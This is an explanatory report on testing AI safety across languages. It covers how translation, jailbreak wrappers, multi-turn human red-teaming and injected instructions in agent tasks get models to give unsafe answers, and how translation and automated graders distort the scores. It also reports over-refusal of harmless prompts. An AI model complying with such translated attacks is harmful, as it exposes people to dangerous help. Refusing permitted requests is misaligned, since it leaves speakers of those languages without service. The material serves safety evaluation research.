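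Real models aren't this random, but their results do vary. Many testers sample the model's words with some randomness, small changes in wording can turn a refusal into an answer, and graders make mistakes. A tester can estimate how much of the conditional rate is noise by sending the English requests again, perhaps reworded, and computing the rate from English to English. If that rate were 8%, a 10% rate into Swahili could be mostly noise, while a 30% rate would suggest a real difference between the languages.

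Each measure is useful for a different purpose. Someone whose request the model has just refused in English, and who is considering a translation program, needs the conditional rate. A hospital that plans to use the model in Swahili needs the plain unsafe rate in Swahili. For a safety case that relies on English tests, the gap is the obvious figure, since it is the error from treating the English score as the Swahili one.

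### Seventy-eight low-resource languages

Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Of the requests a model answered safely in English, the mean share it answered unsafely in translation ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

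Migone is a vice-president at Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data to AI developers, according to a company press release (Welo Data, 2026). The company also sells safety evaluations in many languages, so it benefits when developers worry about safety across languages. Welo Data (2025) announced the first results in November 2025, with another employee, David Harper, as lead author. If the October 2026 paper analyses the same answers, the ten models it covers are all at least a year old.

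For *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), Welo Data drew prompts from MultiJail, AdvBench and three other public datasets, translated them with commercial software, had people check samples, and used an automated grader. The prompts included harmful, controversial and safe ones. The company collected more than 210,000 answers, or about 266 prompts for each model in each language.

The company's account reports gaps rather than conditional rates like Migone's, and readers need both. In the group of models with the largest gaps, the unsafe rate rose by 20 to 25 points from English to the low-resource languages. In other groups it rose by about 15 points or by 6 to 9. The last group had a gap of less than 6 points, but only because those models had high unsafe rates in every language, including English. They would look like the best of the ten if judged by the gap alone, but could look like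 the worst on the conditional measure. A model that fails at random 40% of the time in every language, for example, has a conditional bypass rate of 40% even though it has no gap. Migone's range of 21.9% to 44.4% therefore can't be read as the amount of safety lost when prompts are translated.

Welo Data found that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60 to 90% higher in two African language families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. The two families were Niger-Congo, which includes Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, and Nilo-Saharan, which is spoken in eastern and central Africa. The percentage increase in the rate of unsafe answers would be smaller than the increase in the odds. If the rate were 30% in the Indo-European languages, for example, it would be 41 to 45% in the other two families.

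Migone is more careful about this pattern than the company's publicity was. The order of the families is much the same for all ten models, but it is confounded with failures of the translation software, which produced degenerate text for some languages. Every model received the same translations, so bad ones could have pushed all ten results in the same direction. Bad translations less easily explain why the models differ in how their results vary across families, and Migone found that those differences were significant and remained after every control. Some of the effect of language family is therefore probably real, but the shared order is not a reliable ranking of the most dangerous families.

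Rankings of models are even less reliable. Migone calculated the bypass rate from one set of answers under three conditioning schemes, all meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the scheme.

A model can look worse in translation because it was safer in English. In an invented example, model A answers 600 of 1,000 requests safely in English, all of them easy to recognise as harmful, and 20% of these become unsafe in translation. Model B answers the same 600 safely, and only 15% of them become unsafe. But B also answers 300 harder requests safely in English, and half of those become unsafe in translation. B's conditional rate, the share of its safe English answers that become unsafe in translation, is therefore (90 + 150)/900, or 27%, compared with 20% for A. B does better on the 600 requests that both models answered safely in English, but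 its rate includes harder requests that A had already answered unsafely in English.

The study's finding that translation often turns a safe answer into an unsafe one is more reliable than its exact percentages. The finding agrees with work by people who have nothing to sell, and Migone's caveats about translation and rankings would not help sell a product. The percentages depend on one company's translations and grader, and on a measure that also counts reversals that happen by chance.

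### When translations get different labels

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports 12.8% agreement across languages, a figure that calls for the same care. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrote 500 prompts in English about matters such as caste, religion, health and politics in South Asia, and native speakers translated them into 12 languages of the region, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia and Nepali. Ten models answered all 6,000 translations, and GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

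In 12.8% of cases, all twelve translations of a prompt received the same one of four labels. The other 87% can include cases where every answer was safe. If a model refuses a harmful request in Tamil and gives a harmless answer to it in Urdu, for example, that counts as disagreement. A quarter of the prompts were harmless controls. Unanimity among twelve is also a hard standard. If each label independently had an 84% chance of matching the usual one for that prompt, all twelve would match only about 12% of the time. The grader's inconsistency adds to the disagreement, since its labels matched those of human annotators only moderately well (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement).

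The unsafe rates in the same study are more useful, and they vary widely between models. Across all prompts and languages, the share of unsafe answers was 1.0% for Grok-3, 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, 20.7% for GPT-4o Mini and 49.5% for Qwen 1.5, a small open-weight model. Even if all of Grok-3's unsafe answers had been in one language, its unsafe rate in that language would have been about 12%.

Mistral 7B, another small open-weight model, refused 61.6% of IndicSafe's harmless prompts in Punjabi. A test with only harmful requests would not reveal this fault. On such a test, a model that refuses nearly everything in a language would get an excellent safety score, even though it would be useless to people who speak that language.

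### Small and reversed gaps

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages and found no single pattern. These are the unsafe rates for 200 plain harmful requests from HarmBench, another public test set:

| Model | English | Lowest in another language | Highest in another language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
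| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 3.0% (German) | 8.0% (Bengali) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 1.5% (Bengali) | 6.0% (Swahili) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0% | 3.5% (Chinese) | 39.5% (Swahili) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 12.0% (Chinese) | 47.5% (Telugu) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 4.0% (Spanish) | 49.5% (Telugu) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 8.5% (Spanish) | 54.0% (Bengali) |

The four open-weight models were each at least 36 points less safe in their worst language than in English. GPT-4o's largest gap was 4 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 was no safer in English than in any other language. Claude gave 12 unsafe answers in English and 3 in Bengali. These counts are too small to be strong evidence that it is less safe in English, but it clearly was not much safer in English.

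There are also signs of progress. On AdvBench, the dataset that Yong, Menghini and Bach used, GPT-4 failed on 69 of 520 requests in Bengali in 2023, while GPT-4o later failed on 4. The two tests used different translations and graders, and OpenAI had two years to train on the public dataset, so the drop may overstate GPT-4o's improvement. On HarmBench, GPT-4o's failure rate was still twice as high in Bengali as in English.

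*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) found that simply translating a single request into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa or Zulu was ineffective at jailbreaking commercial models, whereas Zulu alone had worked on GPT-4 more than half the time in 2023. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in other languages.

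A reversed gap, where a model looks safer in another language than in English, can occur because the model understands that language poorly. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Attacks on GPT-4o Mini succeeded 18% of the time in English and 41% in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was about equally safe in all three languages. Aya 101, an open multilingual model, was 35 points less likely to give an unsafe answer in Yoruba than in English, but it understood too little Yoruba for this to be evidence of good safety training. Llama 3.1 8B also looked safer in Yoruba than in English, by 23 points, but less safe in Pidgin, by 12. Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English, so the model may have understood those requests well enough to answer them. A tester who finds a reversed gap should first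 check whether the model can answer harmless questions in that language.

These small gaps are hard to reconcile with Migone's results, in which no model had a mean bypass rate below 21.9%. The measure must explain part of the difference, because it counts reversals in one direction only. The languages also differ. Atil and colleagues tested three low-resource languages, all with tens of millions of speakers, while most of Migone's 78 probably have far less text online. A commercial model could do well in Bengali and badly in a language with a hundredth of the data. On present evidence, small open-weight models are likely to have a large gap in low-resource languages. The best commercial models are unlikely to have one in widely spoken languages, at least with plain requests, but it is an open question whether they have one in most smaller languages.

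### Adding a jailbreak or a defence

Plain requests are the easiest for a model to handle safely. Atil and colleagues repeated their test with two published jailbreaks, one that restates the request in formal logic and one that surrounds it with instructions meant to prevent a refusal. The safety ranking of the languages changed. English had been the safest language overall for plain requests but became the least safe with the logic jailbreak. Telugu went from third least safe to safest. The researchers suggest that a model must be good at a language to follow convoluted instructions in it, and that the jailbreaks therefore work best in the languages the models know best.

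That is a trend across models, and individual models could depart from it sharply. With plain requests, Claude Sonnet 4 had an unsafe rate of 6.0% in both English and Swahili. With the second jailbreak, its unsafe rate was 0% in English and 47.5% in Swahili. GPT-4o's rates with the same jailbreak were 15% in English, 5% in Turkish and 82% in Bengali. A tester who had compared only plain requests would have correctly concluded that Sonnet 4 was as safe in Swahili as in English for ordinary users, but would have missed that attackers could get far more unsafe answers in Swahili.

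Defences didn't carry over reliably across languages either. Atil and colleagues tried a prompt that encourages the model to check the safety of its own answer. With plain requests, it worked well for GPT-4o in every language. For Qwen2.5 7B, it cut the rate of unsafe answers in Swahili from 17% to 3% but raised the rate in English from 11.5% to 27.5%.

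## Checking translated tests and automated grading

Most scores reported so far depend on a translation and on a grader, and either can be wrong. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024), a benchmark in five languages, follows the usual method of machine-translating an English test set and grading the answers automatically. This is cheap and lets people run tests in languages they cannot read, but they may not notice errors in the translation or grading.

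### What can go wrong

Many English test sets are public, and a developer may have trained its model on them, deliberately or not. The model then refuses the English originals more reliably than it would refuse new requests, which makes the gap between English and other languages look larger than it is. *All Languages Matter* (2023), an early safety benchmark in ten languages, required that models had not already trained on its material.

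Translation can lose or soften the intent of a request. An English request about growing weed becomes a gardening question if the translation program picks the wrong noun for "weed". The model then gives harmless gardening advice, and its score depends on which version of the request the grader is given. If the grader is given the translation, it will mark the answer safe, and the model gets credit for handling a harmful request it never received. A grader given the English original may mistake the advice for compliance and mark it unsafe.

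A request garbled in translation usually makes the tested model look safer. The model may refuse it, ask what it means or talk about something else, and all of these count as safe answers. A language model used as the translator may also answer the request instead of translating it, as some of the models tried for *LLMs Lost in Translation* did. Other models refuse to translate harmful text, and if testers drop those requests, the translated set ends up milder than the English one.

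Even a correct translation usually leaves English names, institutions and laws in place. A request about evading American taxes, translated into Swahili, doesn't show how the model handles a request about evading Kenyan taxes. Harms with no English counterpart are missing because every item was first written in English. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) therefore uses 25 harm categories specific to each country, drawn from local institutions, online platforms and laws. *BabelSafe* (2026) starts from 17 regional regulatory sources and treats Canadian French separately from French. Proofreading translations doesn't solve the problem. Professional translators proofread the text of *All Languages Matter* twice, for $3,000, and more than 99% of a sample then passed inspection. The paper still warns that the sentences may not represent harm in the cultures concerned.

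An automated grader may be less accurate in the target language than in English. It can miss harmful details or flag a harmless answer that it has misread. Some testers translate the answers back into English before grading, which avoids the grader's mistakes in that language but introduces the translation program's mistakes.

These errors can be combined in a simple model. Let *u* be the share of properly translated requests that would draw an unsafe answer, and *g* the share that translation spoils so badly that they cannot draw one. Let *s* be the share of unsafe answers that the grader catches, and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The measured unsafe rate is

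*m* = *s*(1 − *g*)*u* + *f*[1 − (1 − *g*)*u*]

If *u* is 20%, *g* is 30%, *s* is 70% and *f* is 2%, the measured rate is 11.5%, little more than half the true rate. If *u* is 2%, the translation is perfect, *s* is 90% and *f* is 6%, the measured rate is 7.7%, nearly four times the true rate. Wrongly flagged answers distort the results of the safest models most, because nearly all of their answers are safe.

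### Human testers against machine translation

Marx and Dunaiski, whose single translated requests mostly failed against commercial models, also tested whole conversations in Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu. They started with 537 English conversations in which people had jailbroken a model over several messages, translated them into the four languages with Google Translate, and kept the 55 that translated best. In the automated test, a program sent each message in order, regardless of the model's replies. Native speakers then worked from the same conversations, correcting the opening message and writing the later ones in response to the model's answers. They could send up to ten messages.

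| Language | Automated | Human testers | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 |
| Reported average | 59.8% | 75.8% | 16.0 |

The results in Marx and Dunaiski's own table are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that translation quality is the critical factor in whether a jailbreak works in a low-resource language. The English testers had no translation to correct, yet their success rate rose by 15.3 points, more than the average of 11.5 for the four African languages. Afrikaans gained most, although its machine translations were the best of the four and needed the least correction.

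Human persistence is the more likely explanation for most of the rise. A person who sees a refusal can try another approach, while a script just sends the next message. But the English gain doesn't measure persistence alone. The human testers used three models, while the automated averages are consistent with 385 conversations, 55 with each of seven models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, the hardest to jailbreak. The human testers also judged for themselves whether their conversations had succeeded.

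The headline 16-point rise is somewhat too large. The automated average gives each language equal weight, but the human one doesn't, probably because it pools conversations and the testers completed different numbers of them. With equal weights, the human average is 72.1% and the rise is 12.3 points. The paper's conclusion also gives gains of 28.6% and 30.6% for isiXhosa and isiZulu, which don't match the table.

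Success rates varied more between individual testers than between the two methods. The three isiZulu speakers succeeded in 29% to 79% of their conversations, and the least successful did much worse than the script. Only one person tested Kiswahili, so the 1-point gain there is weak evidence about the language.

Poor translation probably lowered the automated scores in isiXhosa and isiZulu, where models gave more nonsensical and unrelated answers. Marx and Dunaiski report a correlation of up to 0.92 between translation quality and jailbreak success. But the four languages rank in the same order by translation quality as by amount of text online, so the correlation could equally reflect how well the models understand each language. To isolate the effect of wording, someone would have to correct the scripts, change nothing else, and send both versions to the same models.

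The English row matters as much to a safety case as the others, because testing with a fixed script understated what a persistent person could get from these models even when no translation was involved.

### Translated, localised and native requests

A tester can avoid some of these faults by localising the requests (rewriting them for a country's institutions, customs and idiom) or by having speakers of the language write new ones. Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) combined translated, localised and native material in *LinguaSafe*, a set of 45,000 entries in 12 languages. In the samples they checked, they found errors in 71% of plain machine translations into Bengali and 36% of those into Malay. After a language model had assessed and revised the text and people had corrected it, the rates fell to 12% and 3%. The errors they looked for ranged from mistranslation to punctuation and date formats,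 so a translation with an error may still have kept the request's intent.

Localising requests also creates a bias. Ning and colleagues told their reviewers to keep each request at least as harmful as the original, and allowed them to make it more harmful. This guards against softening, but a localised request may then be more harmful than its English counterpart, and that would partly explain a higher unsafe rate.

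LinguaSafe took its native material mostly from forums and social media, and used two safety classifiers to pick out the harmful texts. This would have excluded local slang or insults that the classifiers didn't recognise, though these are a main reason for collecting native text. LinguaSafe doesn't give separate results for its three kinds of material, so readers can't tell whether native requests reveal more than translated ones.

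In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) made a more controlled comparison. They had a language model replace the words that made 200 HarmBench requests harmful with labelled blanks, such as one for an illicit substance. The model then translated these templates and rarely refused, because the text no longer asked for anything harmful. It filled the blanks with either generic terms or local ones, such as the names of real groups, events and institutions. Other models checked the results, which covered 60 languages.

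Five of the seven leading open-weight models gave unsafe answers less often to localised requests than to translated ones. The unsafe-answer rate fell from 13.1% to 5.9% for Apertus 70B, a Swiss model, but rose from 10.1% to 12.4% for the 8B version. Local terms fitted only about 27% of the templates, however, so these averages may compare different mixtures of requests. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore also compared localised and translated versions of the same requests in twelve languages, keeping the wording around the blanks fixed. In this comparison, local terms raised Apertus 8B's rate from 11.2% to 13.1% and lowered the rate for Olmo 3.1, another open-weight model, from 14.0% to 13.3%.

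However, the two versions often succeeded with different requests. Of the requests that succeeded against a model in at least one version, fewer than half succeeded in both, and roughly a quarter succeeded only when localised, so a tester who used only translations would have missed them.

Neuwinger and colleagues' data don't quite support their conclusion that translation alone cannot find these failures, because a second batch of generic terms might have found many of them too. On another set of requests in the same study, testing only one filling of each template missed about half of the templates that at least one filling could break. The localised requests also missed slightly more failures than they added. The study therefore makes a strong case for testing several versions of each request, but a weaker one for localising them.

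*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) found similarly mixed results inside small models. The study measured how strongly literal and localised requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili activated the internal pattern that separates harmful from harmless requests in English. The literal version generally activated this pattern more strongly in Hausa and Twi, but one model showed the reverse in Amharic.

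*Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents CompositeHarm, a benchmark of 280 English requests machine-translated into five Indian languages. Students fluent in each language corrected the translations. A single automated grader classified each answer by whether it was a refusal and whether it was harmful. The table gives averages for three models, with the last column calculated by subtraction.

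| Language | Refused | Unsafe | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

Some of the answers in the last column were irrelevant to the request. When asked in Kannada for a phishing email, one model replied with facts about the Kannada language and the silk of Karnataka. In Shukla and colleagues' own figures, the share of such answers is 56% in both English and Gujarati. Yet they write that the share is much smaller in English, and they take the large share as a sign that safety breaks down outside English. The choice of requests is a more likely cause, since half came from a dataset that, as they note, mostly led to hallucinated or off-topic answers.

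Bad translation tends to hide unsafe answers, so it is a less likely explanation for their rise from 4.7% in English to about 22% in Gujarati. The grader could still have marked too many Gujarati answers as unsafe. Llama 3 8B also contributed most to the average, with unsafe rates above 45% in both Gujarati and Kannada.

A test set written in the target language avoids translation into that language. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) contains 2,951 short requests written directly in Albanian, in the style of ordinary users. The researchers release the set only on request, which makes it less likely to end up in training data. Its English versions come from Google Translate and were not systematically corrected, so a tester who used them to compare a model's safety in the two languages would move the translation errors to the English side.

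Requests written natively can also miss parts of a language. The Albanian requests use the standard language, and Zaghouani and colleagues warn that the set may underestimate risks because harmful slang often occurs in dialect and informal speech. Results also depend on how testers select native requests. People in Nigeria wrote requests for *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, without seeing existing English examples. The developers then discarded the requests that GPT-5.2 trivially refused, which left 343. This makes the test harder, so jailbreak success rates will be higher than they would be for all the requests people originally wrote.

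Translated and native requests are best used together in a safety case. Matched translations measure how results differ from those in English, and native requests test for harms that the English set left out.

### A checking procedure

A tester with a machine-translated set can check it in five steps, most of which need speakers of each language.

1. Have native speakers review a random sample in every language before running the test. They should judge separately whether the meaning survived and whether a full answer would still be harmful. *MrGuard* (2025) combines the two in one scale: 0 if the request no longer has the same safety label, 1 if it does but the meaning has changed, and 2 if both survive. For *AfriGuard* (2026), a dataset in African languages, three people also rated whether each scenario was plausible in its country. If a hundred sampled requests show no fault, the true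 fault rate could still be about 3%.

2. Translate the requests back into English and compare them with the originals. This catches omissions and gross errors cheaply, but some errors cancel out. The garden weed from the earlier example comes back into English as "weed" and looks perfect. Back-translation also says little about stilted wording or local relevance. A strict filter narrows the test as well, because the requests that survive may be the simplest. Marx and Dunaiski's kept about one conversation in ten. A useful control is to send the back-translated English to the model. If the results differ from those for the original English, translation alone is changing them.

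3. Give incoherent and off-topic answers their own label, in English too. In Marx and Dunaiski's test of 47 single requests, the language had a clear effect on what kind of answer the models gave. When they merged nonsensical answers with safe ones and compared both with harmful ones, the effect was no longer statistically significant. A high share of incoherent answers means that the test has learned little about refusals in that language.

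4. Check the grader in each language. Speakers should label a sample of answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the sample needs enough unsafe answers to estimate how many the grader misses. With *s* and *f* from this sample, the tester can correct the measured rate to (*m* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). In the earlier example this turns 7.7% back into 2%. The correction doesn't restore requests that translation spoiled.

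5. Repeat the test with several wordings of each request and several runs of each wording, using the same numbers in English. Otherwise the language with more attempts will seem to have more requests that can break the model.

A second automated grader can help with the fourth step but cannot replace the speakers, since both graders may be weak in the same language. Neuwinger and colleagues had two other models regrade 5,000 answers. Agreement with the original grader on which answers were unsafe was only moderate (0.40 and 0.46, where 1 is perfect), mainly because the original grader also counted partly compliant answers as unsafe. The graders agreed more on the direction of the results. The original grader had found three cases in which models were less safe in translation than in English. One new grader confirmed all three, and the other confirmed two.

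Requests labeled harmless need checking as well. In the same study, safety experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. A model that refused the disputed requests would have seemed to over-refuse more often than it did.

### What a machine-translated result can support

Without any of these checks, a machine-translated test still provides some evidence about attackers who use translation programs, because they send the same stilted text as the tester. If a speaker of the language confirms that an answer gives harmful help, that one answer disproves a claim that the model always refuses such requests, however poor the translation was.

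A developer can also use the test to compare two versions of a model, with the same translations and grader. A jump in the unsafe rate is a good reason to investigate, even if it turns out that the new version just understands garbled requests that the old one didn't. Using the test to rank languages by safety is much riskier, because translation quality varies between languages, as it did in Migone's study, and so does grading quality.

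A low unsafe rate is the least reliable result, because it can occur when translation loses a request's harmful intent, the model's answers are incoherent, or the grader misses harm. Before a developer uses a low rate to argue that a model is safe for Swahili speakers, people who know Swahili need to check the requests and the grading, and the test needs to include some requests originally written in Swahili.

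## Government-led testing in many languages

Checking translated requests and graded answers requires native speakers of each language tested, and governments can find them by dividing the languages among several countries. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, did this in an exercise whose results came out in June 2025. An AI safety institute (AISI) is a public body that tests AI models and develops ways to test them. Singapore led the exercise, and Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the main aim was to develop a common method, and the scores are only indicative.

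### The joint exercise

The teams began with 699 English prompts from three public datasets. The set contained 100 prompts each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property violations, 148 on privacy, and 251 jailbreaks, many of which were designed to make the model ignore its instructions or reveal a secret. Native speakers of Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu then translated the prompts into their languages or corrected machine translations.

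The network reports over 6,000 newly translated prompts. Nine complete sets would total 6,291, but some teams used only part of the material. The Cantonese set had 148 prompts and the Farsi set had 248, and neither included jailbreak prompts. Jailbreaks were the hardest category, so an overall score in Cantonese isn't comparable with one in Japanese.

Singapore ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B). The results list them as Model A and Model B without identifying which is which. A third model graded whether each answer was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. Speakers at the institutes then judged the same answers, and their verdict overrode the model's where the two differed.

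### Scores by language and type of harm

On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Both models did slightly worse outside English, but the score in every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English score.

Those averages hide larger differences. In French, for example, the models scored only about 1 point away from English overall, but they did 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks and 6 to 8 points better on one set of prompts about private information. (That set had 36 prompts, so the French advantage amounts to two or three answers per model.)

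Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of the five categories in every language in which it was tested. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. Japan's team found that the attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. Korea's team looked at 127 cases in which a model answered the Korean and English versions differently. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 cases and only in English in 29. A conditional bypass rate would have included only the first 98.

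The type of jailbreak mattered at least as much as the language. In French, both models responded acceptably to over 90% of one type and only 20% of another. A different mix of attacks would therefore have produced a very different score for the same model in the same language.

Privacy was the exception to the general pattern. English scored below the best other language by about 8 points for Model A and 14 points for Model B. Comparing English with whichever language did best exaggerates the gap, but the gap also reflects the models' tendency in English to give a warning and then share the information anyway. Canada's team describes a prompt asking for a schoolgirl's mock exam results. In English, one model asked for more details so that it could help. Both models refused the Telugu version on privacy grounds, though they replied in English.

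### How the grader compared with people

The grader and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of labels in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). These figures probably include disagreements about whether an answer was a refusal, which matter less for safety. France's team, at least, reports that in 97% of cases the grader and annotators agreed on whether the answer was acceptable, and that they disagreed more often about refusals.

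A disagreement rate is a poor guide to how many unsafe answers a grader misses. Japan's team published enough detail to work this out for the 400 prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property:

| | Unacceptable according to people | Of these, caught by the grader | Unacceptable rate, people | Unacceptable rate, grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 81 | 41 | 20.3% | 10.3% |
| Model 2 | 30 | 11 | 7.5% | 2.8% |

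The grader and the annotators disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable in only 59 of these 800 cases, or 7%. But in all 59, the grader had passed an unacceptable answer, and there were only 111 unacceptable answers in total, so it missed more than half of them. Relying on the grader would have made Model 1 look about twice as safe in Japanese as it was, and Model 2 nearly three times as safe.

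The annotators could see the grader's verdicts and the model's name while they worked. They never overruled a verdict of "unacceptable", which could mean that the grader was always right or that the annotators deferred to it. If they deferred, the true rate of disagreement was higher.

Across languages, disagreement most often arose when an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. The grader often accepted the warning as sufficient. In French, it passed an answer in which a model declined to reveal the password "Delta012" but told the user that the password was not "Delta012". In Farsi, the grader recognised a refusal only if it came at the start of an answer. It therefore missed many Farsi refusals, which tended to begin with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt no would be impolite.

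### The same request under another country's law

Canada's team translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One intellectual property prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965, and the copyright in his work expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a model that supplied the whole poem would have done nothing wrong there, and the prompt no longer tested what its writers had intended. The poem is still protected in Britain, where copyright lasts until 70 years after an author's death.

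The language of a request doesn't determine which law applies, whether that language is English or Cantonese. A safety case that covers copyright, drugs or financial advice therefore needs to name countries as well as languages in its scope.

The models rarely answered the Cantonese prompts in Cantonese. One replied entirely in English to half the prompts and entirely in Mandarin to 42%. The other replied in Mandarin to 43% and in a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin to 42%. The scores therefore provide evidence about requests written in Cantonese but almost none about answers written in it.

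### How far the results apply to current models

The scores come from a single run in each language, although Singapore repeated the English test three times and found the results reasonably consistent. Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu each had one annotator. Korea used four, who often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

The teams also seem to have applied the rules differently. Canada's Cantonese annotator accepted an answer with usable details on faking a video of a public figure because the guidelines allowed such answers if they carried a warning, but the annotator objected to that rule. Annotators elsewhere marked similar answers unacceptable.

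Both models date from 2024 and have 20 to 30 billion parameters, according to the network's report, far fewer than the leading models of the time. The report's conclusion describes the exercise as a common approach for testing "frontier models at scale". The approach may suit frontier models, but the percentages aren't evidence about them. The results for Gemma 2 don't contradict the perfect scores that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned in four languages on AIR-BENCH Live.

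Repeating the exercise on a current model would give some indication of progress. But the prompts in all ten languages are in a public repository, and developers may have trained on them since.

The findings about method are less dated. A newer grader may miss fewer unsafe answers in Japanese, but a tester still has to measure how many it misses, and the exercise shows that this can't be inferred from the overall disagreement rate.

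### Agents in nine languages

The network's next exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) gives the full results. In each of nine languages, two agents attempted 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. This exercise added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay.

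In 93 of the tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Another 38 tasks were harmless, but the agent came across a malicious instruction in a file or web page along the way. The remaining 25 were harmless requests that a careless agent could handle dangerously, for instance by posting a batch of messages when one contained a password. All the tools were simulated.

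Pass rates ranged across languages from about 33% to 57% for Model A and from 14% to 35% for Model B. These are not the models from the previous exercise. An agent failed if it behaved unsafely, but also if it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete it, so the failure rate is not the share of unsafe behaviour. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent couldn't carry them out.

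Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages. That is true of the combined pass rates, but a pattern does appear if one looks only at the openly harmful tasks, where an agent could pass only by refusing. The chapters on individual languages give figures for both agents in six languages:

| Harmful tasks refused | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 49% | 33% |
| Japanese | 44% | 27% |
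| Hindi | 41% | 31% |
| Swahili | 33% | 13% |
| Mandarin | 31% | 26% |
| Telugu | 22% | 19% |

(The Swahili and Mandarin rows combine separate rates for fraud and leaks.) Both agents refused more often in English than in any of the other five languages. With 93 tasks and different annotators for each language, the 5-point gap between English and Japanese could easily be chance, but the 27-point gap between English and Telugu for Model A is much too large to be chance. In one fraud task, both agents refused in English to pose as a phone company's customer service and send someone a fake link, but both did it in Telugu.

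Tools made translation harder. If a task contained a name in Telugu script, the simulated tool had to contain exactly the same spelling. Agents sometimes converted such names back into English letters, so the tool found no match and the task broke down. These agents had tried to do harm but failed to finish. The Farsi team suspected that some of its agents' apparent safety also came from a lack of ability.

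Grading was also harder. One automated grader disagreed with people on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The chapters on Hindi and Mandarin report even higher rates, up to 65% for one grader on leaks in Mandarin, possibly because their figures also include disagreements about the kind of failure. Having learned from the previous exercise, the organisers kept the graders' verdicts off the annotators' main sheet.

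A separate part of the exercise measured how well agents could hack. In that part, the teams varied settings such as the agent's tools and how much text it could use, but not the language.

### Singapore's red-teaming challenges

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a test in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries wrote their own prompts, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). They looked for cultural stereotypes in four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, first in English and then in a language of their own country. The organisers told them to behave like ordinary users, not attackers.

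According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), participants flagged answers and gave a reason for each, and an answer counted as a success if a trained annotator accepted it. An accepted answer earned three points if it took one prompt to elicit and one point if it took three.

Noticing the problem often required local knowledge. When asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, one model gave them a Chinese, an Indian and a Malay name respectively. A Singaporean would see three ethnic stereotypes that a reader elsewhere might miss.

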